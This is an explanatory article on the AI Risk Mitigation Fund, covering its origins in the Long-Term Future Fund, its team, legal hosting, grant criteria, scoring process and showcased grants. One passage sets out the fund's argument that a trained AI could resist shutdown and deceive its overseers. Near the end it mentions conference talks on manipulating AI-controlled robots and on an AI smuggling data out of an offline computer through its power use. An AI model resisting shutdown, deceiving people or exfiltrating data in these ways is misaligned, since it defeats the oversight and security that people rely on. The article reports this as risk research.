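# The AI Risk Mitigation Fund: origins, grantmaking and record

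## How the fund began and who runs it

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, is a small charitable grantmaker that uses donations to fund people and organisations trying to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI through technical research, policy work and training for new researchers. It opened in December 2023 as an offshoot of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an older fund with a wider remit. The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it, but the ARM Fund carried on.

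The ARM Fund and the LTFF shared people and applicants, so the ARM Fund's record is easy to misread. Several figures and grants on its website belong to the LTFF, because the ARM Fund's team made those grants while working for that older fund.

### EA Funds and the Long-Term Future Fund

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. One of its main organisations, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), founded EA Funds in 2017 so that donors could support a cause without choosing each recipient. The two later separated, then merged again in mid-2025. In *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026), the director of EA Funds listed four funds, one each for animal welfare, global health and development, the effective altruism community itself, and the long-term future.

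Donors to each of these funds pay into a common pool, and money given to one fund may not go to another. The fund's managers assess applications and recommend grants. The charity that legally holds the pool then carries out due diligence, checks that each grant is lawful, and pays. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025), by Caleb Parikh and two colleagues from CEA, reported that EA Funds had a turnover of at least ten million but only two full-time employees, and that most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors.

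EA Funds made the case for giving through a fund in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), its announcement of the LTFF's replacement. It argued that a fund hears about small projects that a lone donor would miss, can compare thousands of applications, and spreads the cost of legal checks and payments over many grants. The announcement is meant to attract donors, but it also concedes that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities on their own.

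According to the same announcement, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was roughly $42,000, which is small for institutional philanthropy and typical of the LTFF's niche of funding individuals and young organisations that larger funders tend to pass over.

The ARM Fund's home page, *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, gives a second figure of over $20 million for AI risk work in "the last five years". This too is LTFF money. Dividing it by the $35 million would not give the share of the LTFF's grants that went to AI, because the two figures cover different periods. The home page had the same sentence in February 2025 and March 2026, so it is unclear which five years the $20 million covers.

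The LTFF's stated aim was to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The ARM Fund uses the broader term catastrophic risk, which covers harm on a very large scale, whether or not it could end humanity. An AI-assisted attack that killed millions of people but left civilisation able to recover would be catastrophic but not existential. The ARM Fund's stated aim therefore lets it consider less extreme disasters than the LTFF could, but only where AI is the source, whereas the LTFF also paid for work on engineered pandemics and other dangers. The difference was smaller in practice because the LTFF had become mostly an AI risk fund over its last few years, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026).

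### The soft launch

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023) announced its "soft launch" in a post on 27 December. The team had wanted to finish its preparations first, but went ahead because some donors were eager to give before the US tax year ended. American taxpayers generally have to give by 31 December to deduct a gift from that year's income.

The post ended by asking supporters not to link to the fund's webpages in public, for example on Twitter, Reddit or Hacker News. The team said it wanted to keep the launch quiet until it had settled more of the fund's details. But it said it would be grateful if supporters told friends about the fund in person or on private social media.

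The team argued that the fund was needed because spending on AI safety had fallen far behind spending on making AI more capable. It doubted that AI companies could police themselves, given their incentives and perhaps their competence, and thought governments would need careful outside research to regulate well. The fund would therefore support researchers and academics outside the major companies.

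These were equally reasons to give to the LTFF, which already funded such work. The ARM Fund added a pool with a single purpose, so someone in the technology industry who worried about AI but had no particular view on pandemics or the far future could now give only to work on AI risk.

### The team and its advisers

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *About* page names five people. All have the same title, "Program Associate", and the page calls none of them a founder. Their biographies are best read as a picture of the team around the time of the launch:

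- Lawrence Chan was a researcher at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has since taken the name METR. He worked on safety standards for AI companies.
- Oliver Habryka had co-founded Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place.
- Lauro Langosco was a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, where his research included demonstrations of how AI systems can end up pursuing the wrong goals.
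- Thomas Larsen was executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI regulation. He had earlier done technical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- Caleb Parikh led EA Funds and was a manager of the LTFF, for which he had evaluated more than $34 million of applications. (That is the sum applicants had asked for. It happens to lie close to the LTFF's lifetime total of grants, and the two are easily confused.)

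At least one of these entries is out of date, because Loïc Watine became director of EA Funds in January 2026. In July 2026, Habryka described Parikh in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) as managing director of the ARM Fund and head of the LTFF, and himself as chief executive of Lightcone Infrastructure. A month later, Parikh also became an adviser to the LTFF's replacement at EA Funds. Some of the LTFF's managers said then that they would keep making grants part-time through the ARM Fund, but did not specify which of them would. It is unclear whether Chan, Langosco and Larsen are still involved with the ARM Fund.

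Everyone on the list had another job, which was in keeping with how the LTFF worked. Its managers deliberately relied on people who spent only a minority of their time on grants and most of it doing the kind of work they wanted to fund. The reason given in the closure announcement is that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep knowledge of a technical field, so they struggle to back promising ideas that others overlook. The drawback, according to the same announcement, is that dedicated staff are much better at getting through large numbers of small applications.

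The grantmakers have an advisory board. In the launch post, the fund described the board's members as senior academics and senior people at organisations such as Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The board was to meet regularly to review how the team had made past decisions and to refine its strategy. Individual members might also advise on particular grants or help publicise the fund. The post did not describe the board as having a vote on grants or the power to block them.

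The launch post linked to an initial list of advisers. By March 2026 the home page described them only by type of employer: "frontier labs, AI safety nonprofits, leading think tanks, and others". Having advisers from frontier labs is a little awkward for a fund that was justified by the need for scrutiny from outside the AI companies. There is good reason to consult people who build the most advanced systems, because they know things that outsiders do not. But a donor would want to know who these advisers are and whether they advise on grants that affect their own employers, and cannot learn either from a list of employer types.

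### What donors are promised

Under the fund's terms, all of a donation goes to grants, except payment processing fees. The fund raises money separately for its running costs, including grantmakers' wages. The terms do not identify who pays those costs. In 2025, Parikh and colleagues named Open Philanthropy as a funder of operations, though not of grants, for EA Funds as a whole.

A donation made directly to the fund's parent charities is legally restricted, so they may spend it only on the ARM Fund's purposes. If a donor instead gives through the fund's page on Every.org, an American giving platform, Every.org is itself the charity that receives the gift, and it must by law pass the money on without restrictions, whatever the donor has asked for. The parent charity presumably honours the donor's wish, but the donor has no legal guarantee.

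The fund warned donors on its *About* page that their gifts were likely to free up LTFF money, which could then go to other areas, including biosecurity. Economists call this problem fungibility. Suppose a researcher applied to both funds for $50,000 and the ARM Fund paid. The LTFF would then have $50,000 more for its next-best application, which might be a project on pandemics. The donor's money would have gone to AI safety as promised, but the net effect of the gift would have been more work on pandemics.

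How much this mattered depended on how many applicants the funds shared and how often the LTFF would otherwise have paid, and the fund gives no numbers for either. The LTFF was by then spending mostly on AI, so most of the money released would probably have stayed in the field anyway. The problem in this form will end once the LTFF has spent its remaining balance, but a milder version will persist for as long as the ARM Fund considers the same applicants as other funders. For example, the LTFF's replacement supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI, so money released there would stay much closer to what an ARM Fund donor intended.

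### The legal home

According to the ARM Fund's *About* page, donations legally go to one of two linked charities, Effective Ventures Foundation USA or Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). The fund has never presented itself as a separate charity. The two foundations housed a range of effective altruist projects, including CEA and EA Funds, and gave them a legal identity, bank accounts and administrative support.

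Effective Ventures was a temporary host for the ARM Fund from the start. The *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) records that the British trustees decided in November 2023, a month before the fund's launch, to turn all their projects into independent organisations. They expected the charity to wind down afterwards. EA Funds left with CEA on 1 July 2025, but when Parikh and colleagues announced the move, they did not include the ARM Fund among the four funds that CEA would continue to run.

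In late 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed a recommended grant of $530,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn for the general support of the ARM Fund. It listed the receiving charity as "Centre For Effective Altruism Usa Inc.", which the British charity's accounts explain is the former name of Effective Ventures Foundation USA. Today's CEA is a separate company, Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc., and Effective Ventures Foundation USA's donation page redirects CEA's supporters there.

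So the American Effective Ventures charity was the recipient of donations to the fund in 2024. It was still the named recipient in July 2025, when a supporter, Nathan Metzger, was collecting for the fund through an Every.org page titled *Join Nathan to support Effective Ventures Foundation USA, Inc*. The arrangement after that is unclear. The fund's own undated Every.org page still names Effective Ventures Foundation USA as the recipient of donations, but also says that the fund "is hosted at Lightcone Infrastructure", Habryka's organisation.

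The most likely explanation is that the fund moved to Lightcone, or began to, once Effective Ventures was winding down, and that nobody updated the wording about donations. Habryka was on the fund's team, and Lightcone had already received a grant on behalf of another project, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2024. But this is an inference from two lines on one undated page, and it does not settle which charity now holds the ARM Fund's money. In July 2026 Habryka expected the fund to put about $2 million into a single round of grants, listed separately from a similar sum from the LTFF.

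## What the fund says it supports and how it chooses

The ARM Fund promises donors that it will spend their money only on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. People who worry about AI disagree about which work helps, so the fund has a lot of discretion. It explained its approach in the launch post and on several web pages that seem to date from about the same time. These describe the fund's intentions but don't show how closely the grantmakers have followed them.

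### The three funding areas

In the launch post, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund said it would support technical safety research, policy work and field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and training them. This is a conventional list. Coefficient Giving, in *Navigating Transformative AI*, gives almost the same one. (Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy.)

The fund values technical research partly because nobody fully understands how advanced AI systems work. Unlike a conventional program, which follows instructions that a programmer wrote, an AI model learns from examples. The result is a huge set of numbers whose role in any particular answer is hard to work out, even for the model's designers. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to trace how the calculations inside a model produce its behaviour. The fund hoped that this research would uncover dangerous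 abilities in time, or help people design systems that behave more predictably.

The launch post's other technical example was scalable oversight, methods that let people supervise an AI system even when it is better than they are at the task. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides between them. Researchers hope each system will point out flaws in the other's argument that the judge would have missed alone. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave one researcher $25,000 to develop and test this method.

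The fund used "policy" to mean both laws and rules that companies adopt voluntarily. It might pay for work on rules against reckless use of the most advanced ("frontier") systems, or on ways to monitor those systems. Monitoring could start with computing power. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running an existing one, and checks on computer chips could show whether developers are obeying rules about large training runs.

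To build the field, the fund proposed reaching out to researchers who already had the right skills and paying stipends to people who needed time to learn the background. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on 21 grants, includes an early example, a $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study current AI techniques and AI safety before starting a doctorate.

### The case for independent funding

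The fund set out its fears about AI in *Our views on risks from Advanced AI*. Developers want systems that can pursue complex goals, and training may give those systems goals that nobody intended. A system with such a goal would have reason to stop people from turning it off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards, and to deceive anyone who might try. The fund's deliberately simple example is a system that maximises industrial output and turns all farmland over to factories and power plants. The fund also feared that people would use AI to do harm on purpose, for instance by engineering a pandemic. The page treats GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as the state of the art, so its evidence is dated, but the argument about goals does not depend on any particular model.

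Someone who shared these fears might still leave the research to AI companies, which employ many safety researchers and have more money than any charity. The ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* gives four reasons against this:

- Companies profit from moving fast, so they may play down serious risks or prefer safety measures that also help their business.
- Researchers outside the companies may feel freer to criticise them.
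- Companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as tests on large models, and neglect other approaches.
- Companies hire established researchers but do little to train newcomers.

To support its claim about neglected research, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund cited the AI Safety Fund, a $10 million pool announced through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That pool focused on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and on tests for dangerous abilities. Its scope has stayed narrow, and the Forum reserves the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page.

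However, the ARM Fund also listed mechanistic interpretability on small models among the neglected subjects, and companies have not neglected interpretability as a whole. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a survey of organisations in the field, estimates that the AI company Anthropic has 40 staff in interpretability, more than any other organisation in that category. The fund's narrower claim about small models may still be right.

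The fund also expected governments to need outside help, but they have since hired some technical experts of their own. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the UK's AI Security Institute had about 75 people working on AI safety, the European AI Office had 50, and the equivalent American centre had 10. These teams are small compared with the whole AI industry, so the case for outside help remains, but it is weaker than in 2023.

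To show how far safety work lagged, the launch post compared "at least tens of thousands" of capabilities researchers, who make AI more powerful, with fewer than a thousand people working on safety and related policy. The safety figure is now out of date. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same analyst estimated 400 for 2022.

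The analyst produced the 2025 figure by listing organisations and estimating their staff from their websites. Readers objected that this misses people who work on safety in universities or under another label, while an employee of one listed institute thought the count was too high for broad institutes like theirs. The analyst accepted both points, so the true number is uncertain and may well be much higher than 1,100.

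The AI safety field is growing. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

Even so, 80,000 Hours believes that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both staff and funding. This is compatible with Silva's result, because companies do much of their work on new models without publishing it. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate of how AI companies divide their staff, and wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. So the fund was right that there was a wide gap, which has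 persisted even though the safety field has more than doubled.

The ARM Fund is too small to do much about the gap by paying for extra people, so it has to make its difference by choosing grants well. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, which argues for supporting the older fund, estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work. At that rate, the $2 million that Habryka expected the ARM Fund to put into a round of grants in July 2026 would employ about 20 people for a year, which is less than 2% of the 2025 estimate for the field.

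### The seven criteria

The launch post lists seven things that the grantmakers look at. One is the applicant's theory of change, an account of how the work would reduce risk. For an interpretability project, it might be that researchers build a tool and companies use it to find hidden faults in their models and fix them before release. The fund prefers a clear account but will support a vaguer one if the project otherwise looks good enough. It also considers an applicant's track record, though it is open to people with no experience in AI safety who show other signs of promise.

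Marginal impact is the good that additional money would do, as opposed to the good a project has already done. The fund's example is a researcher who does excellent work with $100,000 but could not use millions productively. Habryka applied this test in 2019 as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. He considered the Machine Intelligence Research Institute one of the most competent groups in the field, yet recommended only $50,000 for it because its finances were already sound. He was uneasy about the decision because, if a few organisations are far better than the rest, they may still be the best place for the next dollar after raising a lot of money.

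Hits-based giving means accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. The launch post's example is an obscure policy proposal that will probably have no effect but might influence a national government. On its *Our grantmaking process* page, the ARM Fund compares itself to a venture capital firm that backs many startups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed.

A grant can also be worth making for what it teaches funders, which the fund calls information value. Its example is the LTFF's support for Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's launch post, its team was the first to pay for these videos, when other funders doubted the value of explaining the subject outside academic papers and dense blog posts. The team made the grant partly to learn whether videos would work, and the fund now considers it one of the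 team's better grants.

Habryka's explanation at the time differed a little from the launch post's. When the Long-Term Future Fund gave Miles $39,000 in March 2019, Habryka wrote that Miles was unusually good at video, that his videos averaged about 20,000 views, and that he presented AI safety as a technical problem and kept it out of politics. Habryka didn't mention finding out whether videos worked. The managers may well have discussed it, since they wrote up their reasons only as fully as they had time for, but the launch post may also give the grant a tidier rationale than it had.

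When the LTFF renewed the grant in 2020, this time for $60,000, Habryka reported that average views had roughly quintupled. He said he would not be surprised if more than 15% of the people who had come across AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) in the past year had found it through Miles's channel. This was a guess, and he admitted he did not know how much engagement the views represented.

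In the same report, the Long-Term Future Fund published Habryka's estimate of at least a 5% chance that growing the field at that point was bad. Rapid growth could spread bad ideas, make researchers harder to coordinate, or attract people without the necessary background or talent. The ARM Fund covers such worries under field-wide effects. It wants the field to grow healthily and avoids people who might commit academic fraud or make others afraid to speak openly.

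The remaining criterion is downside risk. A venture capitalist usually loses no more than the money invested, but the fund points out that a bad grant can do active harm. It is especially wary of work that might speed up AI progress, leaving less time to prepare. It also worries about safety-washing, or work that makes dangerous AI look safe. For example, a company might publicise a narrow test that its model had passed, and customers or regulators might then stop worrying about dangers the test did not cover.

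### Testing the criteria on an invented application

The criteria can conflict. In a hypothetical application, two researchers ask for $150,000 to build a tool that shows which parts of a language model produce false statements. The tool would also show which parts do nothing useful, so companies could remove them and build equally capable models more cheaply.

Most of the criteria favour the project. It has a clear theory of change, because developers could use the tool to find and correct dishonest behaviour before they release a model. It would also count in the project's favour if the researchers had published good work before and had no other funding. The tool will probably fail on large models, but every developer could use it if it worked, so the project suits hits-based giving. Other researchers would learn something about the method even if the tool failed. The objection is that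 cheaper models would speed up AI progress. This difficulty is common. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* observes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research, and that genuine safety research can advance capabilities.

To illustrate the conflict with made-up numbers, suppose a project has a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth 100 units of benefit, a 15% chance of an acceleration that does 40 units of harm, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 0.10 × 100 − 0.15 × 40 = +4, so a grantmaker following hits-based giving would approve it. But the fund also tries to reject grants with "a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks". If 15% is too high, the fund would reject the project however valuable the breakthrough might be. The launch post does not specify a threshold or give weights for any of the seven criteria.

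The grantmakers settle such conflicts by scoring applications. According to the ARM Fund, one grantmaker studies the application, writes an assessment and gives it a score from −5 to +5. The fund then invites its other managers to read both documents and add their own scores. It approves the application if the average exceeds a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". Other reviewers then check matters such as charity law, and almost all approved applications pass.

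If four managers gave the invented project 5, 4, 4 and −2, the average would be 2.75, which would pass a threshold of 2.5 but not one of 3. The fund does not mention a veto, so three managers who liked the project could outvote a colleague who thought it dangerous. Averaging can also count against the long shots that hits-based giving is meant to favour, because they tend to divide opinion. A project with scores of 5, 5, 0 and 0 would average 2.5 and rank below one that all four managers scored 3.

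The fund would presumably defend its lack of a fixed formula by saying that its grantmakers hold varied views by design. According to the launch post, they disagree about the specific dangers of AI, when those dangers might arise and what would reduce them, and the fund welcomes this disagreement when it chooses projects. This approach has some merit, because someone who expects dangerous AI within three years should worry more about a small acceleration in AI development than someone who expects it in thirty, and a formula with fixed weights would hide that disagreement.

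LTFF managers with different views could still agree on a grant. In 2020 Habryka doubted the value of safety research that stayed close to conventional machine learning, and believed that most of his colleagues did not share this doubt. He still recommended $75,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group that did such research, and the LTFF published his reservations with the grant. A year earlier he had written that ordinary capabilities research was generally harmful even when people concerned about safety did it, though he was not certain. He might therefore give the invented project a low score where a colleague would give it a high one. The process page sets no minimum number of scores, so whether a divisive application is funded could depend on which managers found time to read it.

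## What the published grants show

The ARM Fund lists twelve grants on its website, but it made none of them. According to its *Grants* page, the fund's team recommended all twelve while working for the LTFF. The fund said it planned to take a similar approach with its own money, so the list gives some idea of the kinds of grants the team favors.

### The twelve grants on display

| Recipient | Purpose | Area | Amount |
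|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang | Second round of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers | Field-building | $300,000 |
| Noemi Dreksler | Two years of surveys of experts and the public on AI governance and forecasting | Policy | $231,608 |
| Alexander Turner | A year of research on interpretability and on how training shapes an AI system's values | Technical research | $220,000 |
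| David Krueger | Computing resources for a research group at the University of Cambridge | Field-building | $200,000 |
| Jessica Rumbelow | Seed funding for Leap Laboratories, a new interpretability organisation | Technical research | $195,000 |
| Akbir Khan | Computing power for experiments on debate | Technical research | $55,000 |
| Arthur Conmy | Six months of interpretability research with Neel Nanda, a specialist in the subject | Technical research | $52,000 |
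| Morgan Simpson | Research on AI safety infrastructure and legal ways to contain technical knowledge | Policy | $31,600 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Nine months of independent safety research alongside a doctorate | Technical research | $30,103 |
| Caleb Withers | Exploratory research on machine learning, China's attitude towards AI, and cybersecurity | Policy | $15,000 |
| Alan Chan | Four-month visit to Cambridge to study whether language models act with later consequences in view | Field-building | $12,321 |
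| Sage Bergerson | Part-time work on a paper about access to computing power | Policy | $2,500 |

The grants add up to $1,345,132. Technical research received about 41% of the money, field-building 38% and policy 21%. This split depends heavily on a few decisions. Without the grant for Dreksler's surveys, policy's share would fall to about 4%. The fund counts the grants for Krueger's computers and Chan's visit as field-building, although both paid for research. Moving them to technical research would raise its share to 57% and leave SERI MATS as the only field-building grant.

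The median grant was $53,500, but the average was about $112,000, because the five largest grants account for 85% of the total.

### What became of the recipients

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says on its home page that it is proud to have funded many of these people early in their careers, and that many later made significant contributions to the field. Hobbhahn, for example, was a doctoral student when the LTFF paid for his research in February 2022. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Conmy later joined Google DeepMind.

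SERI MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on sixteen months of LTFF grants, includes Parikh's account of the programme. SERI MATS had seven mentors when the LTFF made its grant and 15 when Parikh wrote. When the programme began, junior researchers who wanted to try alignment work often had to email strangers or meet a mentor at a conference. Parikh believed that SERI MATS had substantially increased the number of places for such researchers, and reported that it had many more qualified applicants than it could take.

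Rumbelow was one of its participants. Working there with Matthew Watkins, she discovered "anomalous tokens", fragments of text such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that made language models behave strangely. Matthew Gray, the LTFF manager who assessed her application for Leap Laboratories, based his recommendation mainly on that work. He also liked her plan for an interpretability tool that would work on any kind of model.

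Some of the twelve successes are connected. The LTFF paid for SERI MATS and then for an organisation that a SERI MATS participant founded. Chan went to Cambridge to visit Krueger, who is also on the list. Good field-building grants should lead to such connections, but when the LTFF funded people from programmes it had supported, it was partly confirming its own earlier judgements.

Turner's grant shows how the managers could back a person while doubting his research. The LTFF had already given him three grants of about $30,000 each, and another of $115,411 to a team he led. Habryka, who recommended the $220,000 grant, strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research. But he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the LTFF's best in recent years, because Turner had found more of interest in that direction than Habryka had expected. Habryka argued that it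 was especially worth rewarding work that proved him at least partly wrong.

### How much credit the grants deserve

A recipient's later success does not show that the grant caused it. The ARM Fund chose its twelve examples after the grants were made, when it could already see how some recipients were doing. The LTFF paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. If just one in 25 went to someone who would have succeeded without the money, the LTFF would have had 13 successful recipients to cite, one more than the ARM Fund lists.

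The fund also left some large grants out of its showcase. In March 2022 the LTFF gave Jessica Cooper $234,121 to try out a London organisation that aimed to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. Of the showcased grantees, only SERI MATS received more. Nobody could judge the team's success rate without knowing how projects like Cooper's turned out, although the omission does not mean that this one failed.

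Recipients might also have found the money elsewhere. Thomas Larsen considered this when he recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom, an independent interpretability researcher. Larsen expected Bloom would otherwise look for another funder and, if that failed, for a job at a safety organisation. He thought Bloom would probably not get such a job, which made the grant more valuable. Bloom later received more money from another source.

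The problem is worse when an organisation already has money it can spend freely. Parikh recommended $72,827 for Conjecture, an AI safety company, to hold a workshop with Japanese researchers. He suspected that Conjecture might have paid for the workshop anyway, in which case the grant would effectively fund whatever less useful project came next. He was also worried about adding to Conjecture's influence. Because of both concerns, he treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, though he did not think the figure very reliable.

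Published research often has several funders too. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, acknowledges funding from the LTFF and five other sources. Dreksler's grant was for surveys of this kind. The six funders cannot each take full credit for the survey, and readers cannot tell which of them, if any, was essential.

People can disagree even about the value of the research. The report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes the LTFF's support for Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, who worked on sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Anthropic published similar work, and Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, considered both groups' research among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field objected to an earlier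 draft, arguing that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because only its evidence was strong enough to justify other researchers building on it. Zhang found this plausible but not fully convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it.

Of the published grants, the one to SERI MATS is the most likely to have made a difference. The programme created training places when there were few others, and participants could not easily have paid for a round of mentoring themselves. But another funder might have paid for it, and Parikh was not a neutral judge of a programme that his own fund had supported.

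### The LTFF's full record

The two LTFF reports give a better picture of the team's usual grantmaking, because they cover successes, failures and many small grants whose results nobody has publicly assessed.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 16 months | 11 months |
| Amount paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Grants paid out | 327 | 141 |
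| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |
| Applications accepted, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Applications accepted, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

A desk rejection is one that the managers make without a full assessment. Excluding desk rejections, the acceptance rate fell by more than half between the two periods. Average monthly spending fell by about a third.

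Much of the reason was a shortage of money. The LTFF raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022, when less money was available for work on the long-term future. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the managers would have turned down 28% of their earlier 2022 grants under the new standard. Meanwhile, applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the LTFF had just under $1 million in reserve, about what it had recently been spending each month.

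The standard was highest around September 2023, three months before the ARM Fund opened, so the team had a practical reason to look for donors who would not have given to the LTFF. The shortage also affects how to read the showcase, since Hobbhahn, SERI MATS and Chan all received their grants in 2022, when money was easier to get. Someone applying to the same managers a year later faced much stiffer competition.

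The average showcased grant is about three times the LTFF average. Many of the LTFF's grants paid for a few months of study or a small expense, such as $745 for one person to take part in a machine-learning safety course. The LTFF also supported work outside the ARM Fund's remit. Zhang and colleagues list $140,000 for a coordinator of rationality meetups and $16,000 for a wiki on how to rebuild technology after a disaster.

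The amounts on the ARM Fund's website do not always match the LTFF's records. The LTFF recorded $316,000 for SERI MATS in June 2022, while the ARM Fund shows $300,000. For Simpson, the LTFF listed a six-month policy research stipend of $32,653, while the ARM Fund shows $31,600. The LTFF also gave Ossian Labs $55,260 for experiments on debate, which may be the grant that the ARM Fund lists as $55,000 to Khan. The differences are too small to change the overall picture, and the budgets may have changed between approval and payment.

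The LTFF's managers were often frank about their doubts. Linchuan Zhang felt shaky about recommending $200,000 for the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting website, but later felt very good about the decision. By June 2023 Zhang was less sure. The site was doing well, but money for such projects had become so scarce that $200,000 was a much bigger sacrifice than it had seemed a year earlier.

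The reports also describe a grant that involved a conflict between safety and faster AI progress. The LTFF gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn their research on steering language models into academic papers. Their method changes a model's behaviour by adding to its internal activity while it runs. The managers thought the work was good and wanted more academics to criticise it and build on it. But the research could also speed up the development of more powerful systems, because models that are easier to steer are easier to sell. Zhang guessed that the LTFF was right to fund the work, and wrote that the managers were still learning how to make such decisions.

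The managers disagreed about another grant. Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people interested in AI safety, applied for $99,330. One manager strongly supported the application, while two others doubted it was good enough. They worried that the group had taken on too many projects and that weak websites might put newcomers off the field. The managers voted, and the grant passed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the LTFF tended to approve an application if one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because it thought individual enthusiasm was better than consensus at finding big successes. If the ARM Fund's managers kept this habit, they may be more willing to fund long shots than their published scoring system suggests.

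Zhang warned donors in a footnote that the highlighted grants were probably unrepresentative of the LTFF's average grant, and certainly unrepresentative of what an extra donation would fund. The ARM Fund did not give a similar warning about its own selection.

### The ARM Fund's own grants

An early version of the ARM Fund's *Grants* page said the fund had made no grants and hoped to begin in early 2024. By March 2026 the fund had changed this to say that it was "now actively supporting projects" and would publish detailed announcements soon. The twelve LTFF grants were still the only ones on the page, more than two years after the launch.

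No ARM Fund grant can be confirmed by recipient and amount. Searches of the web and research papers found nobody who names the ARM Fund as the source of a grant, but such searches can easily miss small grants.

The fund has probably still made some grants. It had money to spend, including the $530,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2024, which would pay for about 14 grants of the LTFF's average size. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Habryka wrote that he had helped to distribute more than $150 million through four funders, including the ARM Fund. The ARM Fund's share of that total is unclear, but most of the money must have come from the other three, since only small sums are known to have reached the ARM Fund.

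Donors may know more about the fund's grants than the public does, because the fund offers them a quarterly mailing list that includes its grants on its Every.org page, *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*. But first-time donors would need that information before deciding whether to give.

Privacy could explain some of the silence, especially if the fund supports security work. In the eleven months to March 2024, 25 LTFF recipients asked for anonymity and 13 asked the LTFF to leave their grants out of its public reports. But the LTFF published the names of most recipients, so privacy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The ARM Fund's part-time managers may not have found the time to write the announcements.

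### Work on AI security

The best evidence of the ARM Fund's own activity concerns information security, the protection of computers and data from theft or attack. Parikh has cited field-building in this area as an example of the fund's active grantmaking, in which it seeks out or starts projects instead of waiting for applications.

AI security matters partly because someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The thief could then run the model without its developer's permission and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer could not switch off the copy. Protecting the weights takes security experts who understand AI, so bringing people from the two fields together is a plausible way to help.

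The ARM Fund has helped to run several conferences for this purpose. The AI Security Forum (2024) was a one-day event in Las Vegas for about 180 people, timed to coincide with DEF CON, a large hacking conference. The fund ran it with Palisade Research, an organisation that demonstrates dangerous AI abilities. Parikh, a member of the fund's team, had recommended a $98,000 LTFF grant to help start Palisade.

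In *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24* (2024), the organisers said they wanted to recruit people to fill the most urgent gaps in AI security, encourage collaboration, and help participants agree on how well protected AI systems were. They described the event as a continuation of a forum held the year before. The ARM Fund therefore joined a project that had begun before the fund opened.

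The fund partnered with FAR.AI, a research organisation, for the next forum, which took place in Paris in February 2025. According to *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), around 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers attended. One speaker, Alex Robey, described how his team had manipulated AI-controlled robots into blocking emergency exits and carrying out covert surveillance. Another, Jacob Lagerros, explained how an AI system might smuggle data out of a computer with no network connection by varying its power use.

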